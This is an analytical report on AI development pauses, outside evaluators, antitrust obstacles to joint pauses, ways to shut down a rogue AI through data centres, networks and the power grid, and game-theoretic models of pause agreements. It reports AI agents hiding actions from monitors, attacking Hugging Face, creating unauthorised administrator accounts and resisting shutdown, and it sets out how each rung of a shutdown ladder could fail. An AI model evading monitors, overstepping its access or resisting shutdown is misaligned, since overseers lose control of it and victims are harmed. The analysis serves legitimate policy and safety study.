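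Anthropic's delay in November is the hardest case for critics to explain. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to safety work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

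Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market earlier that month, so investors could react at once. The shares rose about 10% on the day of the announcement. Investors did not immediately punish the company for slowing down, although a single day's price can move for many reasons.

A six-week pause is still short compared with the usual gap between American and Chinese models, which Mathur puts at six to 12 months. If Anthropic lost exactly six weeks, it would lose about 12% to 23% of that gap. The company could pause that long and keep its lead over China, although an American rival might catch up. We have no evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI would do if the necessary safety work took a year.

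The strongest complaint is that OpenAI alone decided when to end its September pause, even though it had good reason to want the pause over because it was losing ground to competitors every day. Its staff may well have made the right decision. But if they hadn't, outsiders could not have objected before training restarted, because they didn't know about it.

In the passage that thezvi quoted, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His proposals for legislation would let regulators block a commercial release, as well as internal training or deployment, if they judged the risks unacceptable. Regulators would then decide whether the company could resume. Judging by all six rows of the table, companies appear to have always made that decision themselves.

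### What outsiders have been able to check

Few independent studies have examined whether companies keep their voluntary promises, and these studies depend heavily on what the companies publish. The best known is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani. It scores the public disclosures of 16 companies in detail against the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023.

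The average company scored a little over half the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Scores were lowest on the promise to protect model parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that had excellent security but disclosed nothing about it would also score zero, so the figure measures disclosure as much as conduct. None of the eight commitments was a promise to pause, and the study came out before the pauses of 2026, but it suggests that companies keep their promises unevenly and that outsiders often can't tell whether they have kept them.

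Embedded evaluators could solve part of that problem. These are outside researchers who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators and compared the practice to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. OpenAI made a similar commitment.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its AI monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production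 safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Two evaluators found serious flaws in three weeks, which is good evidence that outside checking is worthwhile. The terms of the review were less encouraging, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and this time the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. They expect more openness in future. They also assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so we can learn little from their findings about whether OpenAI was ready to restart training in October.

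Companies have a legitimate reason to be cautious about evaluators, who could take secrets to a rival. Thezvi argues that this concern has already kept companies from giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. Even so, METR, one of Anthropic's evaluators, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anyone deciding on a pause would need this kind of information.

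### From the 2023 letter to the White House Accord

The companies have become much more willing to discuss slowing down together. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

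Company leaders also disputed whether a pause would have been useful. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling capable agents. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei had an interest in making this argument because he kept building models, but it is partly right. OpenAI's red-teaming in September was useful because its agents were capable enough to find the flaws.

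In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That month, OpenAI's leaders called for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Neither company promised in these statements to stop on its own.

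Employees have pressed for the same option. Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch, reported that 1,178 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support international work on mechanisms for slowing development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the initiative, which was easier to endorse than the 2023 letter because it did not call for an immediate halt.

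In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he gave no calculation to support this.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman replied that companies could start without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Both men stressed that pacing did not mean stopping.

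On 29 September, the heads of both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also signed. The Associated Press described the accord as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, that left open the possibility of later regulation. A voluntary accord gives nobody the power to make a company fix safeguards that an external auditor finds inadequate.

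There is little sign so far that the Accord has changed what companies do. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, whose evaluators have started work. This is consistent with the Accord, but more than two weeks before the signing, Amodei had already committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, so the company would probably have done so anyway. An auditor's visit to a signatory that had not promised one before signing would be better evidence of the Accord's effect.

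### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both published new positions on 30 November. Amodei announced the six-week delay and a second measure aimed at recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring the whole industry to observe such waiting periods, and recommends 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's own.

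The difference is defensible. If a long wait would put a company behind, it makes sense for the company to accept a short wait alone and a long one together with competitors. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, and said the company might lengthen the wait.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) was almost speechless at how short Anthropic's wait would be, at 14 days per model generation. He assumed that AI would reach a critical level of capability six generations after self-improvement takes off, which he considered optimistic. The waits would then add 84 days in total, which would give researchers some time but hardly enough for a legislature to pass a law. During each wait, Anthropic could still use the new model for any purpose the wait doesn't restrict, including safety research.

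OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, is more ambitious in principle and less specific. They propose evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and ask developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They give no figure for any threshold and don't name anyone to judge the safeguards. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control by building it, and urge other companies to make the same commitment.

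They suggest measuring progress mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and improving to one in five lowers it to five. A common threshold could then be a specific perplexity on an agreed collection of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of this kind on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

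Perplexity is useful because it yields one number, which companies can compare if they use the same text and divide it into words the same way. But it has a weakness as a safety threshold, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at acting as an agent without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI's pauses in August and September largely concerned reinforcement learning. The company proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which may prove more important. For the first threshold, it wants developers to show that they can still monitor the model reliably.

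OpenAI has started publishing its perplexity figures over time, despite their value to competitors. It cited its September pause as a reason for wanting common standards, because it had accepted "a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other laboratories were being as careful. This reasoning is probably sincere, and it also means OpenAI doesn't expect to be comfortable continuing to make such sacrifices alone.

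Amodei's position on a joint pause has become less clear. In June, his company expected to pause if others verifiably did so. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. These statements are compatible if he meant that a pause without China would be undesirable. But he also mentioned the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, and these are reasons to oppose even a pause that everyone joins. Thezvi asked him to say plainly whether he would want a pause that included all the relevant parties.

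### Does antitrust law prevent a joint pause?

Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from pausing alone, as the companies did throughout 2026, but it could stop competitors from agreeing to pause together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A court might well put a joint pause in that category, because it is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

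Felstead considers several versions of a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk because the companies have no agreement. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, would be easier to defend than a contract between the companies, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.

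The features that would make a pause effective would also make it look more like a cartel. Competitors would have to commit to pausing, notify one another, check that everyone had stopped and penalize anyone who hadn't. Each of these steps would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition led to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead acknowledges that a court might treat frontier AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no part in any transaction. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and if it lost, it would owe three times the plaintiffs' losses in damages. State attorneys general can also sue, even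 if federal officials have decided not to.

The White House Accord doesn't remove that risk. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape liability for a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved. Companies that agreed to a joint pause at the president's informal urging could not use that urging as a defense either.

Altman and Amodei disagree less about this than they appear to. Altman is right that a company can write safety cases and invite auditors without an exemption. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging", and he is also right if he means joint limits on the pace of development. Inc. Russia reports that Altman has also said it was hard to find a way to slow down that wouldn't look like collusion between the leading laboratories.

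It would also be unwise to exempt AI companies from antitrust law altogether. A few large developers could use a safety agreement to keep smaller competitors out, and Altman has suggested that some people may be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control of the technology. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) looked for ways to permit cooperation on safety while keeping the core principles of competition law.

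The quickest remedy would be for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety cooperation under the rule of reason, as Felstead proposed in an earlier Lawfare article. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Such guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

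A statute would solve the problem more completely. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a specified threshold, the companies would not need an agreement with one another. The statute would also replace the escape clauses in their frameworks, at least for competitors that American law can reach.

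## Engineering and legal studies of stopping a running system

Even if a law required every frontier developer to stop, someone would still have to turn the machines off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this both quickly and legally by cutting the electricity. The paper covers only US authority over the places where models run, so it leaves out foreign data centres and controls built into the models.

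### Six rungs, from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order, starting with the most targeted and least costly. The last resort is cutting grid power.

| Rung | Measure | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
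| 2 | Disconnect the system from networks voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
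| 5 | Compel network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers and exchanges, the data centre's landlord | Many private firms have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The first two steps already show signs of problems. Colgan and colleagues note that agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring and have used credentials their operators didn't know about. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

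A power cut matters only if the measures that come before it fail. The developer might be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to because the system is acting on its own. The system might have compromised the tools for stopping it. Or people might take too long to agree that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn against assuming that several of these failures are unlikely to happen together, because a capable hostile system would have reason to cause them.

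They also concede that legal obstacles would probably matter little in a civilisational emergency, since officials would ignore them. Their argument concerns a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify, when nobody can shut down the software. That seems the right case to study, because officials would still worry about lawsuits.

### Why officials can't simply order a power cut

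American electricity law is mostly designed to keep the power on. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reported that the rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and that their drafters never imagined software in one building harming people thousands of miles away.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run and utilities to deliver electricity during an emergency, which is roughly the opposite of what officials would need to stop an AI system. Another section, added in 2015, lets the Secretary order measures to protect the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency. A lawyer might argue that this covers an AI system attacking power companies, but the argument would be much weaker for one extorting money from hospitals. State rules on disconnecting customers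 generally deal with matters such as unpaid bills and unsafe wiring.

Colgan and colleagues argue that if private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. They describe cutting grid power as a weak backstop at best. They also list five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, on-site backup power, and uncertainty over the law and over which institution should act.

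A judge can grant an urgent order within hours, but the government would first need a legal claim against the right company and enough evidence to support it. If the agent could copy itself to other machines in the meantime, the order would be useless, as the paper acknowledges. In the paper's example, however, the agent does its damage over several weeks, so a court order that took three days would still prevent much of the harm if somebody noticed the problem early.

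Grid operators can't easily fill the gap. PJM Interconnection runs the largest US grid, serving all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. It faces a power shortage from 2027 and proposed that new data centres of 50 megawatts or more supply their own power or be the first to lose it, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan on 9 October, finding that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM therefore can't single out large new users to be disconnected before homes and hospitals (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). Commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centres without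 critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers do, but said that state regulators must write the rules.

That dispute was about power shortages, not dangerous software. But if PJM is not allowed to single out large data centres as a group during a shortage, it would presumably struggle to justify singling out one building because of a program running inside it.

Texas has gone further with a law that its governor signed in June 2025. Under it, state regulators are deciding when and how power can be cut to data centres, The Spokesman-Review reported. This law also addresses strain on the grid, so it serves a different purpose from a stop order. A data centre that switches to its own generators during a shortage relieves the grid, but its computers keep running.

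### What happens when a data centre loses the grid

Data centre owners spend a great deal of money to keep their machines running through power cuts. Batteries take over at once and last long enough for a backup generator to start. Some sites use a spinning flywheel instead of batteries.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, has had three large events of this kind since July 2024, of which the first and the latest are the best documented.

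On the evening of 10 July 2024, a component failed on a high-voltage line and caused six brief faults in 82 seconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW dropped off the grid, according to the *Incident Review* published in January 2025 by NERC, the body responsible for North American grid reliability standards. No utility had disconnected them. Many of the buildings had equipment that counts disturbances and switches to backup power, typically after three in a minute. Those buildings then stay off the grid until somebody reconnects them by hand, and about 1,260 MW didn't return for hours.

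The event on 22 July 2026 was more than twice as large. A line failed at 7:56 am, and about 3,800 MW of data centres moved to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM has experienced. Total demand on its grid fell by nearly 4% within about a minute. The data centres moved back to the grid within 30 minutes, according to the preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). Another event occurred between these two, in February 2025. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer gave 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

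Grid engineers regard these events as a problem, but for the data centre a switch to backup power is "a clean success", as Power Magazine put it. That backup would hinder anyone trying to stop an AI system by cutting the power. Many data centres store enough fuel for a day or more and can order more, so a model could still be running the morning after a utility cut the line.

The events are good evidence that large data centres can run for hours without the grid, but weaker evidence about whether they can run for days, since none lasted that long and no official was trying to turn the computers off. Someone at the site could also shut down the generators or stop fuel deliveries. But a grid cut adds little to the fourth rung of the ladder, because an official who has the operator's help can shut down the facility directly, and without that help the cut may achieve nothing for the first day.

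Cutting off many data centres at once could also damage the grid. In July 2026, the first loss of 2,970 MW pushed up the voltage, which caused a further 1,099 MW of data centres to disconnect. Cutting off a single site is much less dangerous. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the load in the July 2024 event came off at about 60 points, the largest of which lost 85 MW.

### Running a model takes far less hardware than training it

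Officials also have to know which building to shut down. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster of chips, but the finished model can run on a tiny fraction of that number.

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word in the training text. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 500 billion × 35 trillion operations, or about 10^26, just enough to reach the threshold in the American state laws. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the developer needs about 30,000 chips for 100 days.

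An operator running the model mainly needs enough memory to hold its parameters. At one byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, which fits in one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Producing a token takes only about two operations per parameter. A company with millions of customers runs many of these servers, but one is enough for a working copy.

As Colgan and colleagues point out, the places that could run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the places that could have produced it. A server of this kind draws around 10 kilowatts, too little to stand out in a utility's records. PJM started a registry of large electricity users in October, which should help officials find the biggest sites. NERC's draft rules would require operators of computing sites above 50 MW to register with it, according to Wharton, but a site could hold hundreds of these servers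 and stay well below that limit. The limit is sensible for protecting the grid, which is why NERC chose it, but the register would be a poor guide to where an escaped model might be.

### Hosted, licensed and open-weight models

Who controls the machines largely determines how far down the ladder officials would have to go. A **hosted model** runs on servers that its developer owns or directs, so the developer can usually stop it at the third rung, as Anthropic did after the June 2026 directive. Stopping a hosted model still takes some work, since the strongest systems run across many computers and, as Axios put it, there is "no single plug to pull". After tracing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI needed nine days to find and shut down the last known version of the model involved, even though this all happened on its own systems.

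If the developer of a hosted model refuses to act, officials at least know whom to take to court. The AI Kill Switch Act would help most in this case because it would require developers to keep a shutdown mechanism ready. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. Their criticism is a little harsh on this bill, given its shutdown requirement, but it is fair in the next case.

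The Brown paper works through the example of a **licensed copy on rented servers**. A medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation centre, a building where companies rent space for their computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments from them, while the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

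The developer can't help much in this example. Its licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the servers. The second rung fails too, because nobody has a complete list of the agent's accounts. That leaves the building's operator, which has physical access but knows little about what its tenants' computers do and probably has a contract promising them uninterrupted power. The cloud company in the Northgate story was in a similar position when it asked for a signed letter.

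Better contracts could remove part of this difficulty without new laws. Developers could license their models only to firms that accept a remote shutdown mechanism. Data centres could reserve the right to suspend a tenant immediately at a named authority's request, with protection from liability if the request turns out to be mistaken. These clauses would not help if the copy had moved to a building whose operator had never agreed to them.

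The developer of an open-weight model can't shut down the copies that other people run, because it has no connection to them. Officials could still stop one dangerous agent built on such a model by finding its machines and approaching the operators, as they would with a licensed copy. But they couldn't withdraw the model, and anyone with the files could start another agent. Removing the files from public websites would slow new downloads but wouldn't affect existing copies.

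A general stop order against an open-weight model would also mostly affect people using it for harmless or useful work, such as the engineers at Hugging Face who used one to analyse the attack on their company. These users would be more likely to obey the order than someone who wanted the dangerous agent to keep running. The best time to control an open-weight model is therefore before its release, when the developer can still test it and decide to keep the parameters private.

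### Disconnecting networks, and RAND's three global options

If nobody can shut down the facility, officials might try to isolate it from the internet so that the agent could no longer reach its victims, even if it kept running. A large data centre usually has connections to several carriers, so officials would have to reach all of them, and their legal powers over those carriers are uncertain. The president's power under section 706 of the Communications Act depends on a war or threat of war. Isolating one known building is still more promising than cutting its grid power, because a generator can replace grid power but not an internet connection.

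If copies of an AI system had spread across the world, isolating single buildings wouldn't be enough to stop it. Michael Vermeer of RAND analysed three global options in 2025, which Gruetzemacher summarises in his own framework.

The first option is to use other AI tools against the rogue system. One tool would find and delete it, and another would multiply quickly and compete with it for computing resources. Both ideas are hypothetical. Gruetzemacher observes that the tool sent to delete the rogue system would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so responders might end up with two systems they can't control. The competing tool would also take computing power from everyone else, and Vermeer was uncertain whether it could compete effectively.

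The second option is to shut down the global internet. Vermeer considers a complete shutdown particularly difficult. It would also interrupt payments, hospital systems and supply chains, and responders would lose most of their own means of communication. Gruetzemacher thinks a partial shutdown could disrupt a rogue system but expects copies of it to keep spreading.

The third option is a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics and power grids over a huge area. It would disable water pumps, hospital equipment and much else that people need to stay alive. Another nuclear power might also mistake it for the start of an attack. A government seems very unlikely to use this option while it has any doubt about the threat, and it would have plenty of doubt in a fast-moving incident.

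None of these measures looks credible when judged on authority, ability, incentive and past use. Nations sometimes shut down their own internet access, but no one has tried a worldwide shutdown, and no institution has the authority to order one.

### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system needs to keep operating: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. They are ordered roughly by how much shutting each one down would harm people, from least to most, so it makes sense to begin with data centres. At this stage, responders only have to take away the system's ability to act freely. They can look for any remaining copies afterwards.

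The search may never give complete certainty. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" for checks before they return to normal use. If responders still couldn't be sure, they could replace the affected hardware or leave it disconnected. He thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage is already close to threatening human survival.

He also wants automatic circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a system disconnects if the breaker stops working or someone tampers with it. This principle is sound for an agent that maintains software overnight, but it is harder to apply where people depend on the AI system, because every fault in the breaker would interrupt the service.

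The second half of Gruetzemacher's framework covers resilience, partly because interruptions do less harm if people have prepared for them. One kind of resilience makes it harder for a system to escape human control permanently, for example by requiring hardware to check that a human has authorised an autonomous system, or by giving people a physical way to shut down energy infrastructure rapidly. The other reduces the damage from the response itself, through reserves of food and medicine and a more robust power supply. Gruetzemacher argues that these measures can win political support more easily than a pause in AI development. He is probably right about the second kind, since reserves and spare capacity are also useful after storms and cyberattacks.

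His claim that resilience would deter a hostile AI system by making a takeover look riskier is much more speculative. It depends on the system weighing risks much as a cautious government does. The whole framework also rests on argument and analogy, because nobody has had to contain a system like the ones he describes. A physical switch for energy infrastructure would need very good protection, since an attacker could use it to cause a blackout.

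### Are partial controls worth having?

Many writers on AI risk think that the option of unplugging an AI system offers false comfort. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that faster shutdown of servers or data centres may be only "a minor palliative" if AI systems' abilities grow very rapidly after passing an unforeseen threshold. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue. In laboratory experiments, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

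Some people who worry less about rogue AI also oppose a mandatory kill switch. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece published six days after the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced, argues against requiring companies to build one. Any shutdown mechanism does create its own risk, because a hacker or a careless official could set it off.

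The objection about revenue is weaker than it was before 2026. Anthropic withdrew two new products, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. But neither company has had to switch off the main service its customers pay for, which would cost the most, so the objection still partly applies to that case.

The first objection is more serious, because a system whose abilities grew that rapidly might also spread faster than people could stop it. Suppose the number of running copies is multiplied by *g* each day and responders then remove a share *f* of them. The number falls only if *g* × (1 − *f*) is less than one. If copies double every day, responders have to remove more than half of them daily. For example, 100 copies would become 200, and removing 60% of those would leave 80, while removing 40% would leave 120. If the number grows by only 10% a day, removing about one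 in ten each day is enough.

A partial stop can therefore defeat a system only if people can find its copies faster than it spreads. Colgan and colleagues accept the same limit and restrict their analysis to agents that couldn't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Even a stop that leaves some copies running limits the harm, because an agent with fewer machines can do less in a day.

The argument for partial controls is thus strongest on the upper rungs, where they are fast and cause little disruption. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", a circuit breaker in Gruetzemacher's sense. If it works, it would remove the delay of five and a half hours between the alarm and the first stop in July. Unlike a global internet shutdown, it can be tested every month on a developer's own machines, and a false alarm would usually waste some research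 time at worst.

Data centre operators would benefit from practice too. An operator that had shut down a rented hall as an exercise would know who has to approve it, which tenants need a warning and how to stop the generators from starting. Officials will soon know more about whom to call at the largest sites. FERC has ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for computing sites by 31 December 2026, and the accompanying draft rules would register the companies that own and operate those sites. But the standards concern reliable connection to the grid, so an official trying to stop a dangerous system would still have to persuade the operator to shut it down or a judge to order it.

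## Strategic models of a pause agreement between rivals

Even a government that could shut down every data centre on its own territory couldn't shut down its rival's. If it halted its own developers, it might only give its rival the lead, which is roughly why Anthropic dropped its old promise to pause. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when two rivals would both stop and keep their word. The models need only a few numbers as inputs, but nobody knows their true values.

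### One game at two levels of risk

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), presents one of the simplest models. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a careful pace and full speed. One country develops AGI first and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, the careful country's chance drops to *x*. If either hurries, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the added risk of a catastrophe such as loss of control.

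The careful option in this model is to slow development rather than halt it, but the same reasoning applies to a temporary pause. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a country that pauses while its rival races has a 20% chance of coming first. A country that races while its rival pauses then expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, minus the loss both countries share. The table shows one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

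| What the countries do | Payoff if the shared cost is 10 | Payoff if the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 60 | 60 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 74 | 54 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 26 | 6 |

With a shared cost of 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 74 instead of 60 if the rival pauses and 50 instead of 26 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by pausing.

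With a shared loss of 30, a country gets 60 by pausing and 54 by racing if its rival pauses, but it still does better to race if its rival races. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, a joint pause and a race, and both countries prefer the pause.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than the shared cost, *c*, and an assurance game if it is smaller. This expression is what a country gains, before the shared cost, by racing against a rival that pauses. Here it is 0.3 × 80, or 24, so the race becomes an assurance game when the shared cost passes 24. Root (2026) also concludes, from another RAND model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

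An assurance game doesn't guarantee a pause, because a country that pauses alone does so badly. At a shared cost of 30, a country should pause only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will. The required confidence is 24 divided by the shared cost, so at a cost of 60 it is 40%. Greater danger makes a pause easier to reach, but each side still needs some reason to trust the other.

Real governments also decide more than once. In a second version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn interim returns until it does. With the shared cost of 10, racing alone gains 14. If each country sticks to one strategy throughout and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, caution has to earn only about 1.6 more per round than racing alone to keep both countries careful. If the chance is 50%, caution has to earn 14 more. On this reasoning, an agreement is easier to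 make while AGI still seems far off.

### When one side's caution counts

In the RAND model, one country racing is enough to cause the full shared harm. If its rival is already racing, a country can't make the world safer by pausing, so a mutual race stays stable however large the danger.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that only the winner's caution matters. In its model, a state that pauses and still wins does no damage, while a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. The paper then compares the harm of that catastrophe with the benefit of a safe win.

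The model gives two thresholds for equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest when there is little doubt about how to build superintelligence. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races, since speeding up would mostly add to its own danger. Doubling the technical uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can then be confident of winning a race.

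A large lead makes the leading state's position worse, because it may pause for fear of a catastrophe while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion.

The paper also argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new government safety institutes. This seems right for researchers and the public, but these examples are much weaker evidence of what a president would give up to avoid the risk. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

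### The compliance condition

Sceptics often say that nobody could enforce a treaty. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, quotes one of them as claiming that "there is no pause button" and then disputes it. The models suggest that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. A party complies if

gain from cheating < chance of detection × cost of getting caught.

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the loss from getting caught is 40, the chance of detection must exceed 10/40, or one in four, to deter cheating. If the gain doubles to 20, the chance must exceed one in two. If the gain is above 40, even certain detection won't deter cheating.

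Monitoring can therefore sustain a pause even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first column of the table, a country that cheats undetected gets 74 instead of 60, a gain of 14. If its rival notices in time and starts racing too, the cheater gets 50, which is 24 less than if it had gone undetected. A country will comply if the chance of detection is above 14/24, or about 58%.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) gets a lower figure, 32%, from different invented payoffs. At that level of monitoring, a calculating government is barely willing to comply. But a government that cheated anyway, because it misjudged the odds or liked to gamble, would succeed 68% of the time. A country that regards a successful breakout as a threat to its survival would surely want much better monitoring.

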